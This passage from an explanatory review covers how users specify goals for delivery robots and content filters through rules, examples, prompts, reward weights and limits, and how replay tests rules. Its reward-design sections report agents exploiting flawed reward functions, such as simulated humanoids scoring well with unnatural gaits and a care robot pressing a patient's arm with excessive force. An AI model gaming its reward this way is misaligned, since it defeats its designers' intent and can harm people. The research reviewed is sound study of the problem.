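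*Completely Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Bansal, 1988) tested whether people stick to those answers. When people later judged full descriptions that contained a feature they had ruled out, they often ignored what they had said, though the form of the instructions made some difference. *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis* (Mehta, Moore and Pavia, 1992) compared ways of using such answers. In one widely used interview program, eliminating every product with an "unacceptable" feature gave worse predictions than giving the feature the value it would have had if nobody had asked the question. Sawtooth Software, which sells this kind of program, advises customers to avoid the question because respondents are too willing to reject features as totally unacceptable.

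A hard zone on a map is much the same kind of answer. The manager draws it while considering only the corridor, rather than a whole delivery. If the parallel holds, she will draw some hard zones and then prefer a route that crosses them.

The second Waterloo study comes close to testing this, since 30 of its 31 participants accepted at least one route that broke one of their rules. But they had not called their rules unbreakable. Wilde and colleagues had described areas of avoidance as places where robot traffic was "undesired", and the software initially treated the rules as strict. A participant who drew such an area and later let the robot through may have been consistent. Testing the parallel properly would require a tool that lets people choose between "avoid" and "never enter", and records how often they then let the robot into places they had marked "never".

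### Feeling that one understands the robot

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the earlier confidence an illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings dropped much less, or not at all, for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots, so general overconfidence alone doesn't explain the drop.

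The manager could have the same illusion about route planning. She knows the building and has watched the robot drive around it, and she could easily mistake that for knowing how the planner will react to a new zone. If so, her confidence should fall when someone asks her to trace the robot's route under her rules, trip by trip. This too is an inference from household devices. Rozenblit and Keil found more overconfidence about devices with more of their parts in view, so the illusion may be weaker for a planner, which has no visible parts. But the map makes the planner's work look simple, which could strengthen the illusion. The steady ratings in the second Waterloo study don't test this, because participants rated their rules, not their understanding of the planner.

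Even if the illusion exists here, removing it might not lead to better rules. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) reported that people who had to explain how a political policy would work became less sure that they understood it and took more moderate positions. Crawford and Ruscio repeated the experiments with larger samples in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021). People again reported less understanding, but their positions did not become more moderate. A manager who discovers that she can't predict the robot may likewise leave all her zones where they are, or even add more.

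### What the list leaves out

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a branching diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, with a last branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures in each branch and put about 8% under "other". Another group saw a diagram with several branches missing. Judging by the first group's answers, they should have put about 47% under "other", but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

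Hirt and Castellan (1988) suggested that when a branch is removed, people may move its causes to a neighbouring one, for example by counting a flat battery under the starting system. Some of the missing probability would then have been reassigned rather than forgotten.

A rule writer's list contains the trips she thinks of while drawing. If she has deliveries in mind, she may forget that the robot also drives to its charger, and treat the forgotten trips as too few to matter. If this account is right, the worst delays should occur on trips that nobody mentioned.

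Something like this did happen in the first Waterloo study. Blidaru and colleagues also computed the loss of efficiency between every pair of points on the map, which averaged 4,172%. They concluded that participants hadn't generally considered the wider effects of their rules. But most of that figure may come from how the researchers scored points that the robot could no longer reach. They set the length of such a trip to the number of points on the map. If a map had 5,000 points, cutting off one pair that used to be 50 steps apart would count as a loss of 9,900%. Participants also had little reason to care about trips other than the nine named in the instructions. To see whether people overlook trips they do care about, researchers would have to tell all participants the robot's full job, then show some a complete list of trips and others a shortened one while they draw.

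### A cost that isn't in the rule

A manager with none of these weaknesses could still badly misjudge a rule's drawbacks, because the rule doesn't contain the information needed to predict them. When she bans a corridor, the delay is the difference in travel time between the best route that uses it and the best route that doesn't. Her rule identifies the corridor but includes nothing about the second route.

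Suppose two buildings have identical corridors and the manager bans the robot from both. The ban adds 5 seconds to the trip in the first building, where there is a parallel corridor, and 90 seconds in the second, where the robot has to go around by the loading dock. The two zones look the same on her screen. The delay a zone causes can also change after she has drawn it, as in the four-route example, where each ban added more time once the other was in force.

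She could in principle work it out, but nobody does that by looking at a map. Eight stations make 56 possible trips, counting each direction separately, and she would need to find the best route for each trip with and without the rules. That makes 112 searches, and she would have to repeat 56 of them whenever she moved a zone. A computer can do this while she draws.

People will tend to underestimate the drawbacks of the rules they keep if they choose rules whose drawbacks they expect to be small. Ignorance alone doesn't explain this tendency, since a guess can just as well be too high. Say two possible bans would each add 50 seconds, and the manager guesses 20 for one and 80 for the other. Her guesses are right on average. If she keeps only the bans she expects to add less than 40 seconds, she keeps the first, which adds 30 seconds more than she expected. She never learns that she overestimated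 the second, because she never used it.

This account fits the Waterloo results at least as well as the psychological accounts do, and it requires fewer assumptions. It also leads to a different prediction about feedback. If the manager only lacks information, an accurate figure for the delay should be enough to fix her rules. If she is also insensitive to the range at stake, she will keep some rules that she would give up in a direct comparison. The repeat users were more consistent, as one would expect if people learn from seeing what their rules do, but Wilde and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so the repeat users may have differed from the start.

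### When the slow route is what the writer wanted

The delay may not be a mistake. The manager might know that her rules slow deliveries and think the delay is worthwhile because the robot always comes down the same side of the same corridor. Staff who can predict where it will be don't have to keep watching out for it. Findings are mixed on whether people feel safer around slower mobile robots, and predictable movement may matter more to them than speed.

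The first Waterloo study is consistent with this reading. The instructions asked for rules that would let the robot reach its goals safely, and participants then rated how well they had specified the task, a question that didn't mention speed. Someone who cared about predictability could draw restrictive rules, lose 20% in distance and reasonably give herself a 9. In general, the specifications that left more of the map on a shortest route lost less efficiency, so the participants who gave up the most distance also tended to get the most confined robots. Deliberate trade-offs would produce this pattern, but so would careless restrictions, since closing off parts of a map tends to lengthen routes and confine the robot whatever the person drawing had in mind.

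The preference can't explain everything, though, because no one who wanted the robot to make nine trips would choose rules that prevented some of them. Participants may also have drawn so many rules because the researchers had invited them to draw rules.

The most direct way to find out whether a manager knowingly chose the delay her rules cause is to ask her to estimate it before she sees any figures. If she correctly estimates about a minute and a half per delivery, she chose the delay knowingly, but if she says ten seconds, she didn't, even if she later decides to accept it. Whether she keeps the rules after seeing the true figure is weaker evidence, because people can form a preference while answering questions about it.

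Another test is to compare the manager's rules with others that would make the robot equally predictable. Suppose the robot switches between two 60-second routes, which annoys the staff, and a third route takes 80 seconds. If she bans one of the fast routes, the robot will always take the other, with no delay. If she bans both, it will also always take the same route, but every trip will be 20 seconds longer. Her wish for predictability doesn't explain the extra 20 seconds. She may have another reason, such as the number of people who work along the fast routes, and she could say so if a tool offered her the option of banning only one.

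Such a comparison needs a good measure of predictability, and entropy is a rough one. In the second study, participants' rules reduced the entropy of the map by 12% on average. Entropy describes how many options the planner has at each point, which a person standing in the corridor can't see. It would be more informative to have staff mark on a floor plan where they expect the robot to go, and to compare their marks with its actual route under each set of rules. If staff predict the route no better under the manager's slow rules than under faster ones, the delay isn't making the robot more predictable, as she wanted it to.

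## Choosing how users state what they want: rules, examples, prompts or weights

So far the manager has only been able to tell the robot what she wants by writing rules. A tool could instead let her mark past trips as good or bad, describe what she wants in a sentence or two, or give numerical weights to the things that matter to her. Each method requires different knowledge from her and leads to different mistakes.

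| Form | What the manager might enter | What she has to know | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | "No entry to the break corridor" | Which places, times or words pick out the cases she means | Catching cases that share those features but not her reason |
| Examples | Twenty past trips, each marked fine or not fine | Whether each trip is acceptable | Leaving out a kind of trip, so that the system has to guess |
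| Prompt | "Don't disturb people on their breaks" | How to describe her aim in general terms | Using a word that the model applies more broadly or narrowly than she does |
| Weight | "A second in the corridor is as bad as five seconds of delay" | How much of one thing she would give up for another, and how the amounts add up | Giving a high score to behaviour she doesn't want |
| Limit | "In the corridor at most 1% of the time" | How often she would tolerate it | Setting limits that the robot can meet only by neglecting its job |

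### One filter built in three ways

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared rules, examples and prompts. Their 37 participants, nearly all undergraduates, had no programming experience. Each imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove". On average, they marked 35 for removal. They then built a filter with each method, in random order, with 15 minutes per filter. Wang and colleagues checked each filter against the 100 labels of the participant who built it.

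In the first version, participants labelled more comments to train a classifier, and the software kept picking the comments the classifier was least certain about. In the second, they wrote rules made of word lists. A rule could require a phrase from one list or from each of two lists, and could exclude comments containing a phrase from another. In the third, they described unwanted comments in plain language, with optional examples, and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 judged each comment.

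Precision is the share of removed comments that the participant wanted removed, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed, so false negatives lower it. The average differences after 15 minutes, in percentage points, were as follows. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | Share of all comments judged correctly |
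|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts against rules | −2.3 | +23.2* | +0.1 |
| Prompts against labelling | +7.4 | +20.5* | −0.3 |
| Rules against labelling | +9.7* | −2.7 | −0.4 |

Prompts did best on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, mainly because they caught many more of the unwanted comments. But the last column hardly differs between methods. A filter that removes more comments at the same precision also removes more harmless ones. Suppose one filter catches 14 of 35 unwanted comments and wrongly removes 12 others, while a second catches 22 and wrongly removes 18. The second has much higher recall, 63% against 40%, but makes almost as many mistakes in total, 31 against 33. The better filter depends on which mistakes the user minds more, and participants disagreed about that. One would rather put up with offensive comments than end up in an echo chamber, while another didn't mind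 losing some harmless posts.

Prompts gained their advantage early, with participants on average reaching 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven, then making little progress. Recall with rules kept rising for the full 15 minutes but was still far lower than with prompts at the end. Precision hardly improved with either method. Participants tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment rather than narrow their existing descriptions, and they found narrowing more tiring.

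They also had trouble working out what to change in a prompt. One participant's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, but the filter still allowed it. Many ended up using prompts to imitate the other two forms by listing forbidden words or adding one example after another.

The easiest form for people to use depended on what they wanted. Labelling suited those who could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't say what was wrong with it, and participants rated it the least demanding and least frustrating of the three. Prompts suited clear but general aims, such as removing calls for violence, for which nobody could list all the words. Rules worked well for a particular topic or event, such as when someone affected by a bombing wanted to see nothing about it, but badly when the relation between words mattered. A participant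 who wanted to remove personal attacks on organisations made one list of attacks and one of organisations, but such a rule would also catch a comment that insults a politician and praises a charity.

Wang and colleagues found no significant preference when participants ranked prompts, rules and labelling for real use. Participants read an average of 53 comments while building a filter with prompts, compared with 127 with rules and 133 with labelling. Reading fewer comments matters if they are abusive.

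The study used one political topic and one language model, which Wang and colleagues had set up to answer quickly at some loss of quality. A current model might well do better, particularly on precision, but it would not help someone who can't put their wishes into words. Each comment is also a separate case, whereas a single zone on the manager's map can redirect every trip. For the manager, the results suggest using a rule for a particular corridor, a prompt for a general wish such as not disturbing people, and labelled trips for a vague feeling that the robot gets too close.

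### Weights and what they add up to

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most points under a scoring scheme called a reward function. The weights set how many points each thing is worth. Whoever writes the reward function has to foresee which behaviour will earn the most points in total. If the manager gave the robot a point for every minute it spent outside the break corridor, it could get a perfect score by never leaving its charger.

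People with training make this kind of mistake too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave a small task to 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students. A simulated agent on a grid, with food in one corner and water in another, had to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants assigned points to each of the agent's four possible states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. They could have given 1 point for every fed step and 0 otherwise, which all the available algorithms could learn from, but almost everyone wrote something more elaborate. Of the 30 schemes, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they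 were in opposite corners.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. As a ranking of how good each condition is, this looks sensible. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent manages ten meals before it gets thirsty. The round trip earns

$$9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 - 9 \times 1 = 3.7$$

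points over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. By staying at the water and never eating, the agent earns 0.3 on every step on which it isn't thirsty. The best behaviour under this scheme is therefore to keep drinking. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each condition was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that points accumulate.

Trial and error is the usual way to find such mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 review, found that all eight publications on self-driving cars whose authors described their process had relied on it. But a scheme's success in one trial may depend on the algorithm used. Booth and colleagues trained standard versions of three algorithms on every scheme their participants had tried. Of the 22 people who had tried several schemes and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had passed over a scheme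 that did much better with at least one of the three algorithms. With one algorithm, a scheme that a participant had rejected scored 138,092, while the participant's final choice scored 1,031.

That test is strict, because doing much worse with just one algorithm counted against a participant who might have been tuning for another. But a separate simulation supports the general point. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 schemes by how well one algorithm performed with them, then changed one of the algorithm's settings and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. A customer who has carefully tuned the weights of a learning robot may therefore have to start again after a software update. A planner that always finds the best route doesn't have this problem, because its choice depends only on the map and the weights.

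In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make tuning the weights easier. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander. Participants watched pairs of video clips, learned which clip an expert preferred, and saw how many points their current weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw a single score, from −1 to 1, for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. If the weights match the expert on 12 of 15 pairs and contradict her on the other three, the score is 0.6. Landers trained on these six people's weights reached the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the other five.

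The five could have counted the matches themselves, so putting the information into one number seems to have helped. With groups this small, the true difference could be much smaller than 43 points. People with the score still changed their weights 44 times on average, so the task remained laborious. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the score, warns that it can mislead if the choices it uses don't reflect the person's real preferences.

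Language models can now write reward functions from a description of the task and revise them after seeing the results. This spares users from tuning the weights themselves, but they still have to notice when a high score comes from behaviour they don't want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows this problem in a comparison of several such methods. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own measure, and two raters from the research team found all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. A simulated care robot did well on the official measure for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

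### Limits instead of weights

A weight often represents a requirement the user could state more directly. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal under three further requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They first tried penalties, testing seven weights for each. All seven weights met the marker requirement when it was the only one, and many also gave good results on the main task. Only 2 of 49 combinations worked well with two requirements, and none of the 343 combinations did with all three.

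They then entered the percentages as limits and let the software find the penalties during training. In the basic version, the penalty $\lambda$ for a behaviour changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J - d)\big)$$

where $J$ is how often the behaviour occurs, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the character spends 4% of its time on lava and the limit is 1%, the penalty goes up; once the character is below the limit, the penalty comes down again. These penalties are the shadow prices of the limits. The user says how much lava she will tolerate, and the software works out how many points that is worth.

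When Roy and colleagues imposed five limits at once, however, the character learned to respect all of them but never reached the goal. They solved this by adding a limit that required it to reach the goal in 99% of attempts, and by giving the main task more weight whenever it fell short of that rate. A tool that lets the manager set limits should therefore include a minimum for completed deliveries, because she is unlikely to think of requiring them herself.

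Roy and colleagues had no users in their experiments, so the argument that limits are easier for people depends on the units. Someone who has never trained a robot can understand a percentage of time but not a penalty of 0.25. The comparison also somewhat favours limits, because the software could adjust its penalties throughout training while each of the 343 combinations stayed fixed. Good values may also lie between the ones they tried.

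Users can overlook what matters even when a rule uses a familiar unit. If the robot drives for ten hours a day, a limit of 1% allows it six minutes in the break corridor, and all six could fall within the same 15-minute break. A limit on time in the corridor during breaks would suit the manager better, or a ban if she wants none.

### Treating the words as evidence

Whichever of these forms the user chooses, the system could still take it too literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that the system should treat a written objective as evidence about what its writer wanted in the situations she had in mind. In their example, a designer tells a robot to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her objective doesn't penalise it, and a robot that maximises the objective as written may drive into it. Few people would say that she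 wanted this, or that she should have listed every hazard.

The inference assumes that people tend to write objectives that work well where they expect to use them:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, V(\tilde{w};\, w^*, \tilde{M})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is what the designer wrote, $w^*$ is what she wants, and $\tilde{M}$ is the situation she had in mind. $V$ is the value, judged by $w^*$, of the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces in that situation, and $\beta$ is how skilled the system assumes she is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each thing she might want.

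Suppose the robot can take a 60-second route through the break corridor or an 80-second route around it, and the manager bans the corridor. If she minds the robot being there as much as 50 seconds of delay, the ban saves her the equivalent of 30 seconds, and with $\beta = 0.1$ per second the formula gives a 95% chance that she would write it. If she doesn't mind at all, the ban only adds 20 seconds, and the chance is 12%. The ban therefore multiplies the odds that she minds this much, rather than not at all, by about eight.

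Now suppose builders seal the floor of another corridor, and driving over it while it is wet would ruin it. The manager would have written the same rules whether or not she cared about wet floors, because the building had none then, so their omission is no evidence that she doesn't care. A cautious planner can then choose the route that does best under the worst plausible reading of her wishes. Suppose the route over the wet floor takes 60 seconds, the detour takes 90, and the damage, if she cares about it, is as bad as 100 seconds of delay. The worst-case totals are 160 and 90 seconds, so the robot takes the detour.

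Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this approach in simulations on a grid, without human designers. It largely kept the robot off the lava in simple cases. It did less well when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the terrains the designer knew about, because the classifier labeled some lava as a familiar terrain.

The results from Booth and colleagues support the basic idea, because many schemes worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. They also show two difficulties. First, the task called for a scheme that worked in every layout, so the system can't assume that designers have considered everything they were supposed to. Second, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers' errors are random, but most of the trained participants made the same error of judging each condition separately. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018)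 deals with the first difficulty by having people write a separate objective for each map. The software then infers an aim that fits all the objectives, using the map each one was written for.

The cautious robot would avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. If the builders opened a shortcut with an unfamiliar floor, the robot might keep using the old route because the manager had never told it that such floors were fine. More seriously, she could no longer predict the robot's behaviour from her rules alone. It would also depend on the software's assumptions about which situations she had in mind, what she might want and how competent she is. Two managers who drew identical zones on different earlier maps could get different behaviour, and neither would see the reason on the screen. Some users care about this a good deal. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study thought prompts caught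 more unwanted comments, but preferred rules because it was clear what went into them.

One compromise is to carry out her bans exactly as written and use the inference only to find cases her rules don't settle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer follow-up questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) develops a method that looks for situations likely to expose a flaw in a written objective and shows them to the designer. In one, the self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, which a simple measure of difficulty would have rated as easy. The designers in those tests were simulated. A manager who saw in advance that the robot would cross the wet floor could write a rule against it, and the robot could follow that rule literally.

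## Testing a rule on past or simulated cases before it is used

A user can find out in advance what her rule would do by replay, which means running a draft rule on stored or simulated cases. For a comment filter, the procedure has six steps:

1. Collect real comments, including harmless ones, in roughly the proportions in which they arrive.
2. Run the draft rule on all of them without letting it remove anything.
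3. List what it catches and, as far as possible, what it misses.
4. Show which word or condition caught each comment.
5. Revise the rule.
6. Run the new version on comments that played no part in the revision.

The last step is easy to skip. Someone who adds an exception for every wrong removal she sees will soon have a rule that makes no mistakes on those comments, but it may do no better on others.

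Replay takes more work for a robot than for a comment filter. A filter's decision on one comment doesn't change the next one, so it's enough to count what the rule catches. If the manager bans a corridor, she can see from last week's log that 140 of 1,000 trips used it, but not how long those trips would have taken by another route. To find out, the software has to plan those 140 trips again under the new rule.

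### Why a few test posts mislead

Volunteers moderate the communities on Reddit, a discussion site, with the help of a program called AutoModerator, whose rules they write themselves. A rule has one or more checks, each of which looks for any word or phrase from a list, and the rule acts on posts that meet every check. In 2021 AutoModerator accounted for 58.9% of the content that moderators removed.

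*ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with five moderators who write AutoModerator rules. None of their tools could estimate a rule's effect in advance, because AutoModerator applies a new rule only to later posts. Two of the five tested their rules by posting from spare accounts. Wrong removals were hard to find even after a rule was running. Readers can report a post that a rule misses, but a moderator usually learns of a wrong removal only if the author complains or the moderator searches the log, and one of the five said he didn't often search it.

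To see what testing with the spare accounts can miss, suppose that 100 of a community's 10,000 posts are unwanted. A keyword rule catches 80 of them, but it also catches 198 (2%) of the other 9,900.

| | Unwanted posts | Harmless posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Kept | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |

Of the 278 removals, 198 (71%) are wrong. A moderator who tests the rule on ten invented unwanted posts will see it catch about eight, which looks good. Her test can't reveal wrong removals because it includes no harmless posts. Adding ten harmless posts would hardly help. Even if they were as varied as real ones, there is an 82% chance ($0.98^{10}$) that the rule would let them all through. With 100 posts of each kind, the rule would remove about 80 unwanted posts and 2 harmless ones, so only 2% of the removals in the test would be wrong.

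The rule treats each kind of post the same way in all these tests, and only the mix of posts changes. In a rougher community where 1,000 of 10,000 posts are unwanted, the same rule would make 800 correct removals and 180 wrong ones, so 18% of its removals would be wrong. This is a reason to replay a rule on the community's own posts and to be careful about copying one that works well elsewhere.

Replay makes wrongly removed posts fairly easy to find, because they are all among the 278 posts the rule caught. The 20 posts it missed are scattered among the 9,722 it kept, about one in every 490, and few volunteers will read that many.

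### How ModSandbox looks for likely mistakes

Song and colleagues' tool, also called ModSandbox, has four functions. The first is a sandbox where the moderator imports her community's posts. When she applies a draft rule, the posts it catches turn blue, and a bar shows their share of the total. The second is a pair of collections, one for posts the rule should catch and one for posts it should not. A bar on each collection shows the share of its posts that the rule currently catches.

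The third function breaks the rule down by showing how many posts each check and each word catches, in the whole community and in both collections. It also highlights the words in a post that triggered the rule. A moderator can see, for example, that the word "work" accounts for most of the posts that the rule catches but she wanted to keep.

The fourth ranks likely mistakes. A language model called a sentence encoder turns each post into a vector, a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar vectors. ModSandbox averages the vectors of the posts in the "should catch" collection and compares every other post with that average:

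$$s(p) = \frac{v_p \cdot \bar{v}}{\lVert v_p \rVert \, \lVert \bar{v} \rVert}$$

Here $v_p$ is the post's vector and $\bar{v}$ is the average. The score is 1 if the two point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Posts the rule did not catch are listed from highest score to lowest, so that possible misses come first. Posts it caught are listed from lowest to highest, so that possible false alarms come first.

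The order therefore depends on the moderator's own examples. If she collects two very different kinds of unwanted post, the average may resemble neither.

### What moderators did with it

Song and colleagues tested the tool with 20 active moderators, half of whom had experience with AutoModerator, using 595 posts from a forum about careers in computing. In one task, participants wrote rules to find posts asking whether or how to get a computing job without a related degree. In the other, they looked for posts relevant to Covid-19. Participants had three sample posts for each task.

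All twenty participants first wrote the best rules they could with a basic system for browsing, searching and sorting posts. Ten then revised their rules in ModSandbox, while the other ten tried again with the basic system. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of ModSandbox from the effect of a second try.

In the degree task, the first drafts by the ten people who went on to use ModSandbox caught between 6 and 552 of the 595 posts. After revision, the range was 19 to 275. All six people whose drafts had caught more than 50 posts narrowed them, and the other four broadened theirs. In the comparison group, six people changed nothing in either task. One person who did revise the degree rule raised the number of posts it caught from 36 to 467.

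ModSandbox clearly got people to revise rules that were far too broad or too narrow. It is less clear whether the new rules were more accurate, because the study had no reliable labels to check them against. Song and colleagues hired two people to label the posts, but the two labelers disagreed too often. Their agreement was 0.45 for the degree task and 0.67 for the Covid task, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers used the labels only to check the ranking, and judged the participants' rules in two indirect ways.

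One measure was how far the participants' rules agreed with each other. On a similar scale, agreement among ModSandbox users rose from 0.04 to 0.16 for the degree task and from 0.61 to 0.73 for the Covid task, while it fell in the comparison group. But 0.16 is still not far above chance. Song and colleagues also point out that people can agree because they all made the same mistake.

The other measure was how similar the caught posts were to the three samples. In the degree task, similarity rose for eight of the ten ModSandbox users, but the change across the group fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.056). In the Covid task, similarity did not change significantly. This measure also favours the tool, because Song and colleagues calculated it the same way as the ranking. Someone who simply followed the tool's suggestions would tend to score better even where the suggestions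 were wrong.

For the degree task, the ranking moved many of the posts that the annotators had labelled as targets to the top of the list, but for the Covid task it hardly did better than sorting by date or votes. Posts that mention Covid can be about remote work, the job market or almost anything else, so they share little of the overall meaning that the ranking measures. The encoder's training data also predated the pandemic. One participant worried that he would miss important posts by concentrating on the suggested ones. A tool could reduce that risk by mixing some randomly chosen posts into the list.

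Participants who found mistakes also didn't always know how to correct them. Three who were new to AutoModerator had trouble turning the posts they had collected into useful keywords. Some others started with a long list of keywords, then added exceptions as they worked through the mistakes one at a time. (Wang and colleagues' participants found narrowing rules tiring.) Participants revised their rules on the same 595 posts used to evaluate them, so the study can't show how well those exceptions would work on new posts.

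Replay gives a clearer answer when the rule's writer can label the cases herself, as with rules about who may see her phone's location. In *Understanding and capturing people's privacy policies in a mobile social networking application*, Sadeh, Hong and colleagues (2009) studied location-sharing rules that users revised after seeing the rules' decisions. Benisch, Kelley and colleagues (2010) tracked 27 people for three weeks and asked them when, where and with whom they would have been comfortable sharing their location. With over 7,500 hours of data, they could work out how accurately different types of setting would have matched those answers.

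Comparing types of setting can reveal a problem that revising the rule can't fix. Benisch and colleagues found that people's preferences depended on the time of day, the day of the week and the place. If an app only lets users name places, someone who is happy to share their location at the office on weekdays but not on Saturdays can't write an accurate rule. The manager has the same difficulty with her loading bay, because her map doesn't let her specify "while a forklift is working".

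### When users choose their own test cases

An experiment with robot specifications gives some reason to doubt that letting people try out a rule helps. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), by Isabelle Hurley, Siu and colleagues, followed up Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag study. Each of the 55 participants judged, for ten specifications, whether each one guaranteed a win.

One group only read the specifications. A second group had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a specification before saying that it always led to a win, or one losing route that obeyed it before saying that it could lead to a loss. A third group did the same, but the software rejected any route that broke the specification.

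The three groups were right 62%, 66% and 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the differences weren't significant. The two groups that drew routes took 36 and 40 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the readers. No group had more than 18 people, so the study could have missed a gain of about ten percentage points. It also lasted only one session, and Hurley and colleagues note that much of the evidence for this way of teaching comes from courses lasting a semester or more.

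People may have misjudged the specifications partly because of which routes they drew. When a specification allowed a loss, the people who got it wrong were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They evidently understood the specification well enough to follow it but didn't find a route that lost. One participant described a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught.

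In replay, the user doesn't choose the cases, so she can't test only the ones that go well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against asking users to make up their own test cases than against replaying a rule on a week of real posts. Hurley and colleagues suggest using software to find edge cases, in which the robot obeys the specification but does something its writer didn't want, and show them to the person checking the specification.

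A tool called STL Debugger does part of this. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how a user writes a formula, uses generated examples to check what it means, and revises it if that isn't what she intended. For the manager's gate rule, "closed until clear", an example in which the gate stays shut after the forklift has gone would reveal the misunderstanding. The evidence that the tool helps comes from the authors' own use of it to write formulas about traffic.

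### Test cases written by a language model

Someone setting up a new forum has no past posts to replay. A language model can invent some, but how useful they are depends greatly on the request. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, describe a tool for people who moderate by giving a language model a written instruction. The tool invents posts that are likely to be ambiguous under the current instruction. The user marks the model's decision on each post as right or wrong. If it is wrong, she gives a reason, and the tool invents three similar posts so that she can check whether the reason holds for those too. The tool then suggests a change to the instruction and runs the new version on every post saved so far.

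Lee and Kahng tested the invented posts on simulated moderators with fixed policies. For example, one rejected all profanity and insults, and another tolerated harsh language but not threats. When the model produced typical posts, only 3.1% exposed a wrong decision by the filter. That share rose to 49.7% when they asked the model for posts that would make the filter fail, and to 63.5% with their own method. A user who asks a chatbot for "some test comments" may therefore see nearly all of them handled correctly and conclude that her instruction is fine. Some of the apparent failures may be mistakes in the experiment, because the simulated moderators relied on a classifier that agreed with human labels only 89% of the time.

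The 63.5% figure comes from posts invented to be difficult, so it isn't the share of real posts that the filter gets wrong. Difficult posts are useful for finding out which posts the user wants removed, but she can't use them to estimate how many harmless posts the filter will remove in a normal week. For that she needs posts in realistic proportions, as the keyword example showed.

Lee and Kahng also ran a study with 16 people. Their method led participants to write more detailed instructions and build larger test sets than a simpler tool did, and the model's behaviour matched participants' intentions better. In a separate simulation, the starting instructions handled 40% of 20 posts by real users correctly. A version of the method without the reasons and the similar posts raised this to 43%, which suggests that fixing single failures does little for other posts.

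Invented tests can be wrong. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a system that translates written rules about access to data into code. A language model then writes two tests for each rule, one with a request the rule should allow and one with a request it should refuse. Of 371 rules, 98.9% passed the test for refusing but only 82.2% passed the test for allowing. The paper attributes most of the failures to faulty tests of complicated rules, not to the rules themselves. A user who can't read the code can't easily tell whether the rule or the test is wrong. The high score for refusals doesn't by itself show that the rules are correct, because a rule that refused every request would also pass the test for refusing.

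A more serious problem is that the tests may repeat an error made in translating the rule into code. The system in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) fills in any details missing from a test request so that the request meets every condition in the translated rule. Suppose a hospital administrator writes that nurses may read patient records, and the translation wrongly adds "during the day shift". The system would give the test request a daytime hour, the rule would allow it, and the test would pass. The test would confirm that the code works as written, but the administrator would discover the mistake only by seeing a nurse's 3 a.m. request refused. Tools should therefore show users the cases and decisions as well as the number of tests passed.

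### What replay cannot show

Replaying a rule on past trips tests it only on what has already happened. If the floors were dry all last week, replaying that week's trips won't show how the robot would behave under the rule on a wet floor, and a longer record helps only with things that have happened before. Earlier rules also leave gaps in the record. If the robot has been barred from the loading bay for a year, the manager can't learn from that year's log how often it would have met a forklift there.

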